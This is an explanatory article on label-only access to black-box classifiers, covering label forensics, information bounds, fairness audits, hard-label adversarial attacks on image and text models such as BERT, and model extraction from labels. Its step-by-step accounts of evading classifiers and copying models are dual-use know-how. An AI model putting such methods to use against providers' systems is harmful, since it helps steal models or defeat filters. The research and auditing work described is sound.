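# Label-only attacks and audits of black-box classifiers, and how the meaning of a label can be inferred

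## What does a label-only classifier reveal, and to whom?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Developers usually build one by machine learning. They collect examples whose classes they know and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output mostly matches those classes. Text classifiers filter spam, flag toxic comments and rate the sentiment of reviews, while image classifiers sort photographs, traffic signs and chest X-rays. Many classifiers run as online services, where users submit inputs and receive results but the model stays on the provider's computers. The least such a service can return is a hard label, which is the single class the classifier assigns, with no score to show how close the choice was.

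People who send a classifier many queries can learn a good deal from the labels alone. Security researchers study model extraction, in which someone uses queries to build a copy of a classifier or recover its weights. Auditors use queries to measure how a classifier treats different groups of people. Label forensics, a newer line of work, uses queries to infer what an undocumented label means from the inputs that receive it.

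Some text classifiers return 0 or 1 for any sentence and come with no documentation. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) picked a newly uploaded one from Hugging Face, a public repository that hosts more than 106,000 text classifiers. It had no description of its training data and no explanation of its two labels. Suppose such a classifier returns 1 for "Your parcel is waiting, click here to confirm". The label might mark spam, commands, sentences that address the reader, or anything about deliveries. A classifier returns some label for every input, even gibberish, so isolated queries do little to define a class, as Du and colleagues point out.

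### Four senses of "label"

Part of the difficulty is that "label" can refer to four things. The label index is the integer the model computes, here 0 or 1. The label name is the text that a configuration file attaches to the index. The intended concept is what the developer wanted the class to capture, such as spam. The learned concept is whatever separates the inputs that receive the label from the rest. In label forensics, "label meaning" refers to the learned concept, which a label has even if nobody named it.

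The names attached to a classifier's class indices can easily be missing or wrong. In the Hugging Face forum thread *I trained, evaluate, and saved my model*, a developer asks why a model returns "LABEL_2" and "LABEL_3" instead of real names. The reply is that the software fills in generic names when the developer specifies none during training. In another thread, *Change label names on inference API*, a developer edits the names in the configuration file after training and finds that the online service still returns "LABEL_0". The suggested fix is to save and upload the model files again, without retraining. A developer could therefore swap "spam" and "not spam" in the configuration file, which would reverse every returned label without changing what the model had learned.

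The gap between the intended and the learned concept is harder to see and can be wide. If every spam message in the training data happened to contain a web link, the model might learn to detect links. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 popular sentiment classifiers on 1,000 Reddit comments that four students had annotated by hand. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.74 in the developers' documentation but 0.41 on the Reddit comments. The students agreed with one another only moderately (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the shortfall may reflect how vague "sentiment" is as an intended concept. Still, a user who took these models' "positive" label at face value would often have been wrong.

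### Access, and how much one answer carries

The target classifier is the one being queried. With black-box access, the querier can submit inputs and observe outputs but cannot see the weights, the architecture or any intermediate calculation. Label-only access is the narrowest form of black-box access, where the outputs are only hard labels. The querier can usually choose each input based on earlier outputs, up to a query budget, which is the number of inputs the provider allows or the querier can afford.

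Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*, describe two situations that fit the label-only assumption. Investigators may seize a device with a model sealed inside a chip, or they may face a remote service that only accepts inputs and returns predictions. The assumption is stricter than necessary for the undocumented classifier on Hugging Face, because users can normally download a public model's files and the output in the forum thread shows a score next to each label. Zhang and colleagues argue that having the file helps less than one might expect, because it is hard to infer a model's purpose from its weights. A method that needs only labels also works when scores or model files are available.

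Classifiers vary in how much they reveal beyond the label. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-level scale, S1 to S5, taken from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). The examples in the table are for an invented classifier with four classes.

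| Level | What the classifier returns | Output for one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The most likely label | dog |
| S2 | That label with its score | dog 0.64 |
| S3 | The top k labels with their scores (here k = 2) | dog 0.64, car 0.23 |
| S4 | All labels with their scores | dog 0.64, car 0.23, ship 0.10, frog 0.03 |
| S5 | The raw outputs | dog 2.0, car 1.0, ship 0.1, frog −1.0 |

The raw outputs, or logits, are the numbers z₁, z₂, … that the network computes last. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into confidence scores that add up to 1:

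pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every raw output leaves the scores unchanged, so S5 contains slightly more information than S4. With only two classes, one score determines the other, so S2, S3 and S4 contain the same information. The 0/1 text classifier therefore has three distinct levels of output: a label, a score, or the raw outputs.

The big drop in information is from S2 to S1. At S1, a two-class model returns "dog" both for a photograph that scores 0.51 for "dog" and for one that scores 0.99. At the higher levels, a small change to the input normally shifts the scores a little, and the querier can learn from that shift. At S1 the output stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the returned label changes.

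Information theory puts a ceiling on what a single hard label can contribute. If a classifier has k classes, and the querier expects class i with probability qᵢ, the average information in one answer is

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ ≤ log₂ k

bits, with equality only when all k answers are equally likely. For k = 2 the ceiling is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For k = 10 it is log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. By comparison, ten raw outputs at 64 bits each, the precision that Jagielski and colleagues assume in one of their attacks, could carry up to 640 bits, roughly 190 times as much.

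An answer often carries much less information than the maximum. If the 0/1 classifier returns 0 for 99% of the sentences a querier tries, each answer carries about 0.08 bits of information on average. Du and colleagues encountered this kind of imbalance with a detector of jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Their standard method generated too few sentences that the detector labeled as jailbreaks, so they had to add sentences from other sources.

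A k-class model reveals at most n log₂ k bits over n queries, which lets us roughly estimate the minimum number of queries for different goals. A network with a million independent 16-bit weights contains 16 million bits, so determining all of them takes at least 16 million answers from a two-class model, or about 4.8 million from a ten-class one. Choosing among 100,000 candidate descriptions of a label takes only 17 two-class answers if the right description is on the list, the learned concept matches it exactly, and every query rules out half of the remaining candidates. In practice, a querier should expect to need more. The bound also counts only the information in the answers, so someone who already knows that the model handles movie reviews has much less left to learn.

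### Who queries a classifier, and what for

The attacker's best-studied goal is to copy the classifier. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives. A thief wants to avoid the cost of collecting data and training a model. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a copy to study in private, for instance to find adversarial examples (inputs with small alterations that cause a wrong label) to use against the target. The motive affects whether the copy should give correct labels or reproduce the target's mistakes.

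Other attackers try to recover the network's weights. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a cryptographic problem, comparing the unknown weights to the secret key of a cipher. Queries can never identify the exact weights, because many different settings produce identical outputs, so an attacker can at best recover a network equivalent to the target. In the common type of network they study, for example, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant the neuron adds), halve its outgoing weights, and leave every output unchanged.

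Training data is a third target. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct inputs from outputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who sees only hard labels can produce only representative samples of each class. Both methods are usually described as attacks on privacy, but a person who suspects that a company trained a model on their records without permission would want to run the same membership test.

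An auditor typically wants only a single measurement. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the auditor has no access to the model, its training data, its code or its documentation, and must estimate from 0/1 answers how differently the classifier assigns the favourable outcome to two groups of people.

Label forensics tries to find out what a classifier is for, whereas the other goals all presuppose some idea of this. An auditor has to know which of the two outcomes is favourable, and someone who copies a classifier without knowing what its labels mean won't know what the copy's labels mean either. Zhang and colleagues point out that cloning, membership inference and model inversion mostly require knowing the target's data domain, the kind of input it was built for, and work poorly or not at all when the domain is guessed wrongly. The investigators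 they describe want to identify that domain for a model they suspect of a role in illegal activity. Du and colleagues want to identify the concept behind each label of a text classifier, to expose hidden biases and misuse.

Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker may not initially know the target's classes, and suggest that the attacker can generally learn them by making queries and observing the answers. This is true when the label names are informative. If the answers are "LABEL_0" and "LABEL_1", the attacker learns little more than that there are two classes.

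A provider cannot tell from a query alone whether its sender is hostile or friendly. The investigators that Zhang and colleagues have in mind go on to clone the suspicious model, which is technically the same thing a thief does. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers defend themselves by monitoring queries, perturbing outputs and limiting access. These defences would probably also hinder an outside auditor whose queries resemble an attacker's. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) instead proposes changing the audit to use queries from which recovering the underlying model is computationally hard, under standard assumptions. This precaution implies that ordinary audit queries can reveal information about the model.

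Label-only attacks and audits are easy to confuse with two related topics. "Label inference attacks" in federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data, recover the labels of individual training records, not the meaning of those labels. Distilling a language model means training a new model on text generated by an existing one, and that text can carry far more information than a label. A passage of 100 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to about 1,560 bits.

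### How common undocumented classifiers are

On Hugging Face, developers describe a model's purpose, training data and limits on a page called a model card. In *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025) found that, of 1.2 million models, over 30% had no card and another 28.9% had an empty card or an unfilled template. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts the share without a card at about 33%. Only 7.1% of 1.9 million models name a training dataset in their metadata, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026).

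Popular models are better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models had some kind of card in January 2026, though the quality was very uneven. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) found that 39% of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads declared a dataset. Of the 1,266 text classifiers among those 97,940 models, 546 declared none. Some of their other figures seem too pessimistic to take literally. The automated tool they used found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, but Kadasi and colleagues, who inspected sentiment classifiers by hand, found at least some information on direct use for about 15% of them.

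A model without a card may still return readable labels such as "positive" and "negative". The most direct evidence on label names comes from the same hand inspection, which covered the 500 most-downloaded sentiment classifiers with three classes. When a card did not explain which number stood for which sentiment, the team queried the model. For 23% of the models, the query returned only a generic name such as "Label_0", which did not identify the sentiment.

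That 23% is probably low for text classifiers in general. The team found its models by searching for the word "sentiment" in their names, and then by reading the output labels of the others, so a model with neither clue could not have been included. The labels in the sample were also easier to interpret than those of the 0/1 classifier with no card, because the task was known. Someone who knows that three labels stand for positive, negative and neutral has only six possible assignments to choose from, and can find the right one with one clearly positive and one clearly negative sentence, provided the model classifies both correctly.

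Better documentation by developers might reduce the problem, but in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 22% of the developers surveyed said they fully document more than four-fifths of the models they release. Users who find gaps in the documentation search other sites, ask other people, test the model themselves, or give up on it.

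## How can repeated labels replace a confidence score?

A confidence score roughly indicates how close an input is to getting a different label. A querier who sees only labels can get similar information by submitting altered versions of the input and noting which alterations change the label. Researchers do this by counting how often the label stays the same under random changes, searching along a line for the point where the label switches, and combining the labels of many nearby inputs to estimate which way the decision boundary faces. These methods matured in research on adversarial examples, which aims to find the smallest alteration that makes a classifier wrong.

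### Voting

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog". The querier adds random noise to it 100 times, submits the 100 noisy versions, and gets "dog" back for 70 of them. The estimated survival rate is p = 0.70, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.79. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries, so reducing it to a tenth would take 10,000 queries instead of 100.

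The label-only attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses such votes in place of the probability, which the classifier does not output. It then improves the image step by step, much as an attacker with real scores would.

A survival rate can differ sharply from a confidence score. A network may return a score of 0.99 for an image right next to the boundary, and voting would reveal how easily noise changes the label. The rate also depends on how much noise the querier adds. If the boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, an input at distance r from the boundary keeps its label with probability Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 0.70 then means that r is about 0.52σ, and the interval from 0.61 to 0.79 corresponds to distances from 0.28σ to 0.81σ. With too little noise,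 all 100 versions keep the label, and the querier learns only that the true rate is probably above 0.97. Choosing the amount of variation is harder for text, as the section on text labels explains.

Developers also use voting as a defence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a "smoothed" classifier that returns whichever class is most likely when Gaussian noise is added to the input, and proves how far an attacker would have to move the input to change the result. Because the developer can only estimate the vote, the system needs a rule for close results. In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), one batch of votes picks the candidate class and a second batch measures its support. The system abstains unless the lower confidence bound on that support exceeds 0.5. At 95% confidence, 70 votes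 out of 100 would pass because the lower bound is about 0.62, but 55 would not because the bound is about 0.46. Fixing the number of votes in advance can waste queries on easy cases, so *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes confidence intervals that remain valid when the developer decides during sampling how many votes to take.

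### Bisection

Voting gives a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary, but bisection can precisely locate a boundary point between two inputs with different labels. The querier submits the midpoint of the line joining the two inputs, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so n queries shrink an interval of length 1 to 2⁻ⁿ. Ten queries shrink it to just under 0.001.

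Another ten queries would narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original length. Bisection is this efficient because each answer provides a full bit of information if the boundary is equally likely to lie in either half.

A line may cross the boundary several times, and bisection finds only one of the crossings, not necessarily the nearest. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) therefore starts at the original image and moves outwards in small, equal steps until the label changes, then bisects only the last step. Bisection also assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. If each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, a ten-step search would avoid errors only about 60% of the time, and a single error makes the querier discard the half that contains the boundary. Repeating the query at each midpoint and using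 the most common label would help, but it would take more queries. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts a well-known image attack to classifiers whose answers vary at random.

Some membership tests use the distance that bisection measures as a substitute for a confidence score.

### Estimating the direction of the boundary

An attacker who wants to change a label by altering the input as little as possible also needs to know which direction to move it. Near a boundary point, the shortest way across is perpendicular to the boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) showed how to estimate this direction from labels alone.

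Starting at a boundary point x, the attacker draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, takes a small step of size δ in each direction, and queries the resulting input. Let φ be +1 if the label is one the attacker wants and −1 if it is not. The estimate is

v = (1/B) Σ_b φ(x + δu_b) u_b

The directions that reach the wanted side of the boundary are added together, and the others are subtracted. The parts that run along the boundary tend to cancel out, leaving the part that points across it.

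Suppose a classifier in two dimensions returns 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants label 1 and doesn't know the rule, but has found the boundary point (0.5, 0.5) by bisection. With δ = 0.1, four queries give the following results.

| Direction u | Input queried | Label | φ | φu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.60, 0.50) | 1 | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.56, 0.58) | 1 | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
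| (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.42, 0.56) | 0 | −1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (0, −1) | (0.50, 0.40) | 0 | −1 | (0, 1) |

The last column adds up to (2.4, 1.2), so the average is (0.6, 0.3). This points about 27 degrees above the horizontal axis. The true perpendicular is at 45 degrees, so the estimate is 18 degrees off after four queries.

Images have far more dimensions, and even a 32 × 32 pixel color image has 3,072 values. On a flat boundary, an estimate from 100 random directions would typically be about 82 degrees off. An estimate 90 degrees off would be useless. The attack still works because it repeats the estimate many times and each one is slightly better than chance.

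The step size δ can be too large or too small. If the boundary is curved, large steps bias the estimate, and Chen and colleagues prove that this bias vanishes as δ approaches zero. But bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, and if δ is smaller than the remaining gap, every step gets the same label and the attacker learns nothing. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance from the original image divided by the number of dimensions d, and bisect until the interval is d^(−3/2) of its starting length. The bisection takes 18 queries for the 3,072-value image and 26 for a standard 224 × 224 color photograph, which has 150,528 values.

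They also correct for lopsided answers by subtracting the average label φ̄:

v = (1/(B − 1)) Σ_b (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b

If 90 of 100 steps return +1 and the other ten return −1, the mean answer φ̄ is 0.8. Subtracting φ̄ from each answer gives every +1 a weight of 0.2 and every −1 a weight of −1.8. This subtraction reduces the random error in the estimate.

The full method, called HopSkipJump, combines direction estimation with bisection. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and bisects towards the original image until it reaches the boundary. It then estimates the direction, moves that way into the wrongly labeled region, and bisects towards the original again. Each round should bring the altered image closer to the original. Attackers who want to recover a network's weights also begin by finding points on its boundary.

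### From a million queries to a few thousand

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on networks that classify natural photographs. It starts from a misclassified image, which can be pure noise, and takes a random walk along the boundary. At each step it tries a random sideways move and then a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the image is still misclassified. The attack adjusts its step size according to the share of sideways moves that stay on the misclassified side. Where the boundary is nearly flat, this share should be about half, so a much lower share means that the steps are too large.

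The Boundary Attack found alterations about as small as those from attacks with full access to the network, but on ResNet-50, a standard image network, it took 1.2 million queries per image to converge. DeepFool, which has full access, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. Brendel and colleagues note that the Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries to reach an alteration that people can barely see.

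Working from labels also let the Boundary Attack succeed against defensive distillation, a defence of the time whose training method hid the gradients many attacks relied on. A standard gradient attack failed against this defence, but the Boundary Attack still worked because the decision boundary remains when the gradients are hidden.

Cheng and colleagues turned the random walk into an ordinary optimization problem. For each direction θ, they define g(θ) as the distance from the original image to the nearest input with a different label in that direction. The label jumps from one value to another, but the distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns. They measure g by bisection and estimate how to improve θ from small random changes u:

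ĝ = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β] · u

In practice, the method averages this over 20 random choices of u. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it reached an average distance of 1.05 in about 52,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 1.11 after 143,000. The saving in queries was smaller on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the method reached 3.11 in 237,000 queries against 3.77 in 261,000. Both attacks succeeded on every image, but that experiment counted any wrong label at any distance as a success, so the distances are the more useful comparison. The method also worked on boosted decision trees, which have no gradients, with about 30,000 queries per example.

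Each value of g requires several queries. HopSkipJump gets usable information about a direction from every query, including the unsuccessful ones that the Boundary Attack discards. Chen and colleagues compared all three methods at fixed query budgets. The table gives the median distance between the original and altered images when any wrong label counted as success. CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 color photographs in ten classes.

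| Method | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 20,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (2017) | 2.78 | 0.27 | 36.86 | 2.71 |
| Cheng and colleagues (2018) | 2.07 | 0.29 | 33.60 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | 0.56 | 0.13 | 9.75 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.56 means that a typical pixel value changes by less than 3 brightness levels out of 255. A version of HopSkipJump designed to limit the largest change kept every pixel within 8 levels of the original for around 70% of the images, using 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well.

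Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Recent work often sets a harder task, the targeted attack, in which the classifier must return one particular wrong class, such as "truck" for a picture of a frog. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuidedRay* that the bottleneck is finding any direction that leads to the chosen class. They consider only directions that raise or lower every pixel value by the same amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. To find a promising list, they check whether each pixel value is higher in the original or in a picture from the target class. In their ImageNet tests, 10% of the directions built this way reached the target class, compared with 0.5% of those built from pictures of other classes.

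GuidedRay varies the reference picture by rotating or cropping it, adding noise, or changing its colors, and tests each resulting direction with a single query. Once a direction works, it measures the distance to the boundary by bisection, then flips blocks of signs and keeps the flips that shorten the distance. It does not average random directions. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also searches a discrete set of directions for the shortest distance to the boundary.

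Yuan and colleagues also reran HopSkipJump on 1,000 images per dataset. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. An attack succeeded if the classifier returned the chosen class and no pixel value changed by more than a set fraction of the full range.

| Dataset and largest allowed change | Method | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 51.8% |
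| | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 0.4% | 1.4% | 16.6% |
| | GuidedRay | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet figures look better than those for CIFAR-100 partly because the limit is much looser. It allows a change of 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, which people would usually notice. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries also rose from 40% to 77% when it had 30 reference pictures of the target class instead of one.

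Training a classifier to resist adversarial examples can make these attacks much less successful. Against two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way, GuidedRay succeeded in 5.7% of cases with 5,000 queries, and no other attack in the test exceeded 1.3%. This is probably because the training moves the boundary farther from ordinary images, so fewer successful alterations fit within the limit.

Attacks that use scores are still generally stronger than label-only attacks, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). Label-only attacks also give a provider a pattern to look for, because they submit many nearly identical inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the number at up to tens of thousands.

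### Why text is harder

All of these image methods depend on small steps. A pixel value can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but there are no such small steps between "dull" and "boring". Language models represent words internally as lists of numbers, and some attacks search among those numbers, but these attacks must turn the result back into words before querying the classifier. An attack therefore can't test the exact midpoint between two sentences or move a sentence by a distance δ in a random direction.

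Researchers replace the continuous steps with word substitutions, usually synonyms. They measure distance by the share of words changed, or by a similarity score from a separate language model. In an example from *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020), a sentiment classifier rated the line "she may not be real, but the laughs are" positive, and changing "laughs" to "chuckles" made the rating negative.

Changing a label usually takes more than one word substitution. With confidence scores, an attacker can delete each word in turn and see which deletion lowers the score most. With hard labels, deleting one word hardly ever changes the answer (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *LimeAttack*), so the attacker cannot tell which words matter.

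Saxena's attack, TextDecepter, avoids this problem by testing words in shorter texts that are closer to the boundary. A review that a classifier labels negative may contain sentences that it would label positive on their own. TextDecepter groups these positive sentences and adds negative ones until the group's label turns negative. In this more balanced text, a single synonym is more likely to change the label, which shows that the synonym moves the text toward the positive label. On long movie reviews from the IMDB dataset, the attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 88% to 31%. It changed about 2% of the words and used about 1,700 queries per review. Without the sentence groups, accuracy fell only to 63%, so the groups accounted for most of the drop.

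LimeAttack works more like the direction estimate for images. It hides random sets of words, records the label each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts the label from which words are visible:

g = θ₀ + θ₁w₁ + … + θₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A large θᵢ suggests that word i helps keep the label from changing, so the attack tries to replace that word early. The attack uses as many masked versions as there are words, so a 20-word review takes 20 queries before the synonym search begins.

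Zhu and colleagues allowed 100 queries per text and counted an attack as successful only if it changed fewer than 10% of the words. Against BERT on MR, a set of one-sentence movie reviews, LimeAttack succeeded 29.2% of the time, slightly more than the best rival's 27.0%. A separate test with a limit of 1,000 queries isolates the value of the ranking more clearly. Attacking words in the estimated order succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 30.1% in random order.

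*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that works from the opposite side of the boundary. It replaces random words until the label changes, then searches for a version that is closer to the original and still gets the wrong label. During the search, it counts how often a change at each position coincides with a wrong label, and uses these counts to decide which candidates to query. Unlike earlier methods, it can return to a position and choose a different synonym.

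Against BERT on MR, LBA succeeded 91% of the time with 50 queries. This rate is not directly comparable with LimeAttack's, which was about a third as high under a 10% limit on the words changed, because Guo and colleagues set no such limit. All the label-only methods in their comparison had the same 91% success rate, since they shared the random first stage. LBA's advantage was that it changed fewer words, 14% on average compared with 22% for the next best method. On IMDB, with 400 queries, the figures were 4% and 14%.

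LBA also outperformed two older attacks that had access to confidence scores. With 1,000 queries per IMDB review, it succeeded 93% of the time and changed 3.7% of the words, while TextFooler, one of the two, succeeded 75% of the time and changed 5.4%. In Saxena's earlier comparison, which used a different network and no fixed query budget, TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and TextDecepter 64%. Better search can evidently make up for much of the information in the missing confidence scores when queries are limited.

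Success rates for text attacks need more caution than those for image attacks, because changing a few words can change what a sentence means. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to judge the sentiment of reviews altered by LBA, 50 from IMDB and 50 from MR. The volunteers gave the original label to 91% of the altered IMDB reviews but only 70% of the MR ones. Some of that gap may come from reviews that were already ambiguous, since judges in the LimeAttack study labeled only 81% of unaltered MR reviews correctly. But GPT-4o, which Guo and colleagues also used as a judge, agreed with the true label for 91.5% of the original MR reviews and only 66% of LBA's altered versions. The substitutions had probably changed the sentiment of many of the short MR reviews, so the classifier was right to change their labels.

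## Can a working copy be trained from labels alone?

The label-only attacks on single photographs and reviews start again with every new input. An attacker can instead make one set of queries, train a model on the labels, and then use or study that model in private. This is the most common form of model extraction. On standard image benchmarks, it works well with labels alone if the attacker has suitable images to submit. Without them, it usually takes far more queries and produces a worse copy.

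### What counts as a good copy

Researchers judge copies by three standards. Accuracy is the share of test inputs to which the copy gives the true class. Fidelity is the share to which it gives the same label as the target, right or wrong. For a target f, a copy f̂ and N test inputs xᵢ with true classes yᵢ,

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Functional equivalence is much stricter, because it requires the two models to agree on every possible input, including ones that no user would ever send.

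Suppose a spam filter and its copy each label 100 test messages. The filter gets 70 right and the copy 80.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 55 | 15 |
| Target wrong | 25 | 5 |

The copy is more accurate than the target, but the two give the same label to only 60 messages, the 55 that both get right and the 5 that both get wrong. The copy would be good enough for a thief who wants a spam filter, but not for someone who wants to find the messages that the target lets through.

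A copy can outperform the model it learned from because training picks up regular patterns more easily than scattered mistakes. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.61% accurate. Trained on 45,000 of its labels, the copy reached 96.67% accuracy and 93.50% fidelity. It matched the target on 98.4% of the test images that the target got right, but on only 21.1% of those the target got wrong. The copy had the advantage of starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. It also learned from the target's labels for CIFAR-10's own training images, which the target had probably learned to label almost perfectly, so there were few mistakes to copy.

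Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies, which would make better classifiers easier to copy. Their results show a strong tendency but not a strict limit, since one copy's fidelity (91.95%) exceeded its target's accuracy (91.76%).

Chance also limits fidelity. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so two copies trained on the same labels will disagree on some inputs. Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that learning-based extraction therefore cannot guarantee high fidelity. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines this ambiguity by randomly switching off parts of an extracted copy to produce 5,000 variants at each of ten settings.

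Making a functionally equivalent copy of a network generally requires recovering its weights. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) shows that this can become exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

### The training loop

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used a copy to attack a network they could reach only through its labels. They had an online service, MetaMind, train a classifier of handwritten digits. The service kept the model and returned only a class for each image. Their attack had five steps:

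1. Collect a small set of starting images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Submit the images and record the labels.
3. Train the copy on all the labeled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one, using the copy as a guide.
5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set.

Step 4 uses the fact that the attacker can see inside the copy. If the target gave image x the label y, and F_y is the copy's score for that label, the new image is

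x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_y(x)/∂x)

Every pixel moves by λ in the direction that raises the copy's score for y. Papernot and colleagues used λ = 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They did this to collect more labels in the directions where the copy's output changes quickly. Reversing the sign of the step every few rounds improved the copy further. Copies trained on noisy inputs instead failed to learn.

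The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images become 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the attacker can double the set for only the first σ rounds and then add one new image for each of κ randomly chosen images per round. For n starting images and ρ rounds, this reduces the total number of queries from n·2^ρ to n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 2,000 queries.

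The MetaMind classifier was 94.97% accurate. A copy that started from 150 standard test images reached 81.20% after six rounds, and one that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad reached 67.00%. Despite their lower accuracy, both copies were useful for attacking the original. When the attackers altered images to fool the first copy, 84.24% of the altered images also fooled MetaMind's classifier. For the second copy, this rate, which researchers call transferability, was 78.72%. The alterations were large, changing pixels by up to 0.3 of their full range, but a person could still read the digits.

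In a second test, on traffic signs, a copy's accuracy was a poor predictor of transferability. Adversarial examples from a copy with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from copies with 71%. The copy's architecture mattered more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. Across nine architectures tested on digits, transferability ranged from 43% to 76%, and it was highest when the copy had the same architecture as the target.

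In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) aimed their queries more directly at the copy's decision boundary. Their attacker divides the query budget into equal rounds. The first round uses random inputs, and each later round uses inputs that the current copy classifies with the least confidence. An input deep inside one class will usually get the label that the copy already predicts, so querying it adds little information. Near the boundary, the target's label is more likely to correct the copy. Machine learning researchers call this approach active learning and normally use it to reduce the cost of human annotation.

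### What the missing scores are worth

For simple models, scores turn extraction into school algebra. A logistic regression with one input computes the score p = 1/(1 + exp(−(wx + β))), and rearranging gives

wx + β = ln(p/(1 − p))

If the model returns 0.269 for x = 0, the log-odds are −1, so β = −1. If it returns 0.731 for x = 1, the log-odds are 1, so w = 2, and two queries have recovered the whole model. With labels only, the same queries return 0 and 1, which shows that the boundary lies somewhere between the inputs. Bisection would then locate it at 0.5, but no number of further labels could distinguish w = 2, β = −1 from w = 20, β = −10. Both models switch at the same point, so a copy can match every label even if its score changes much more or less sharply than the original's.

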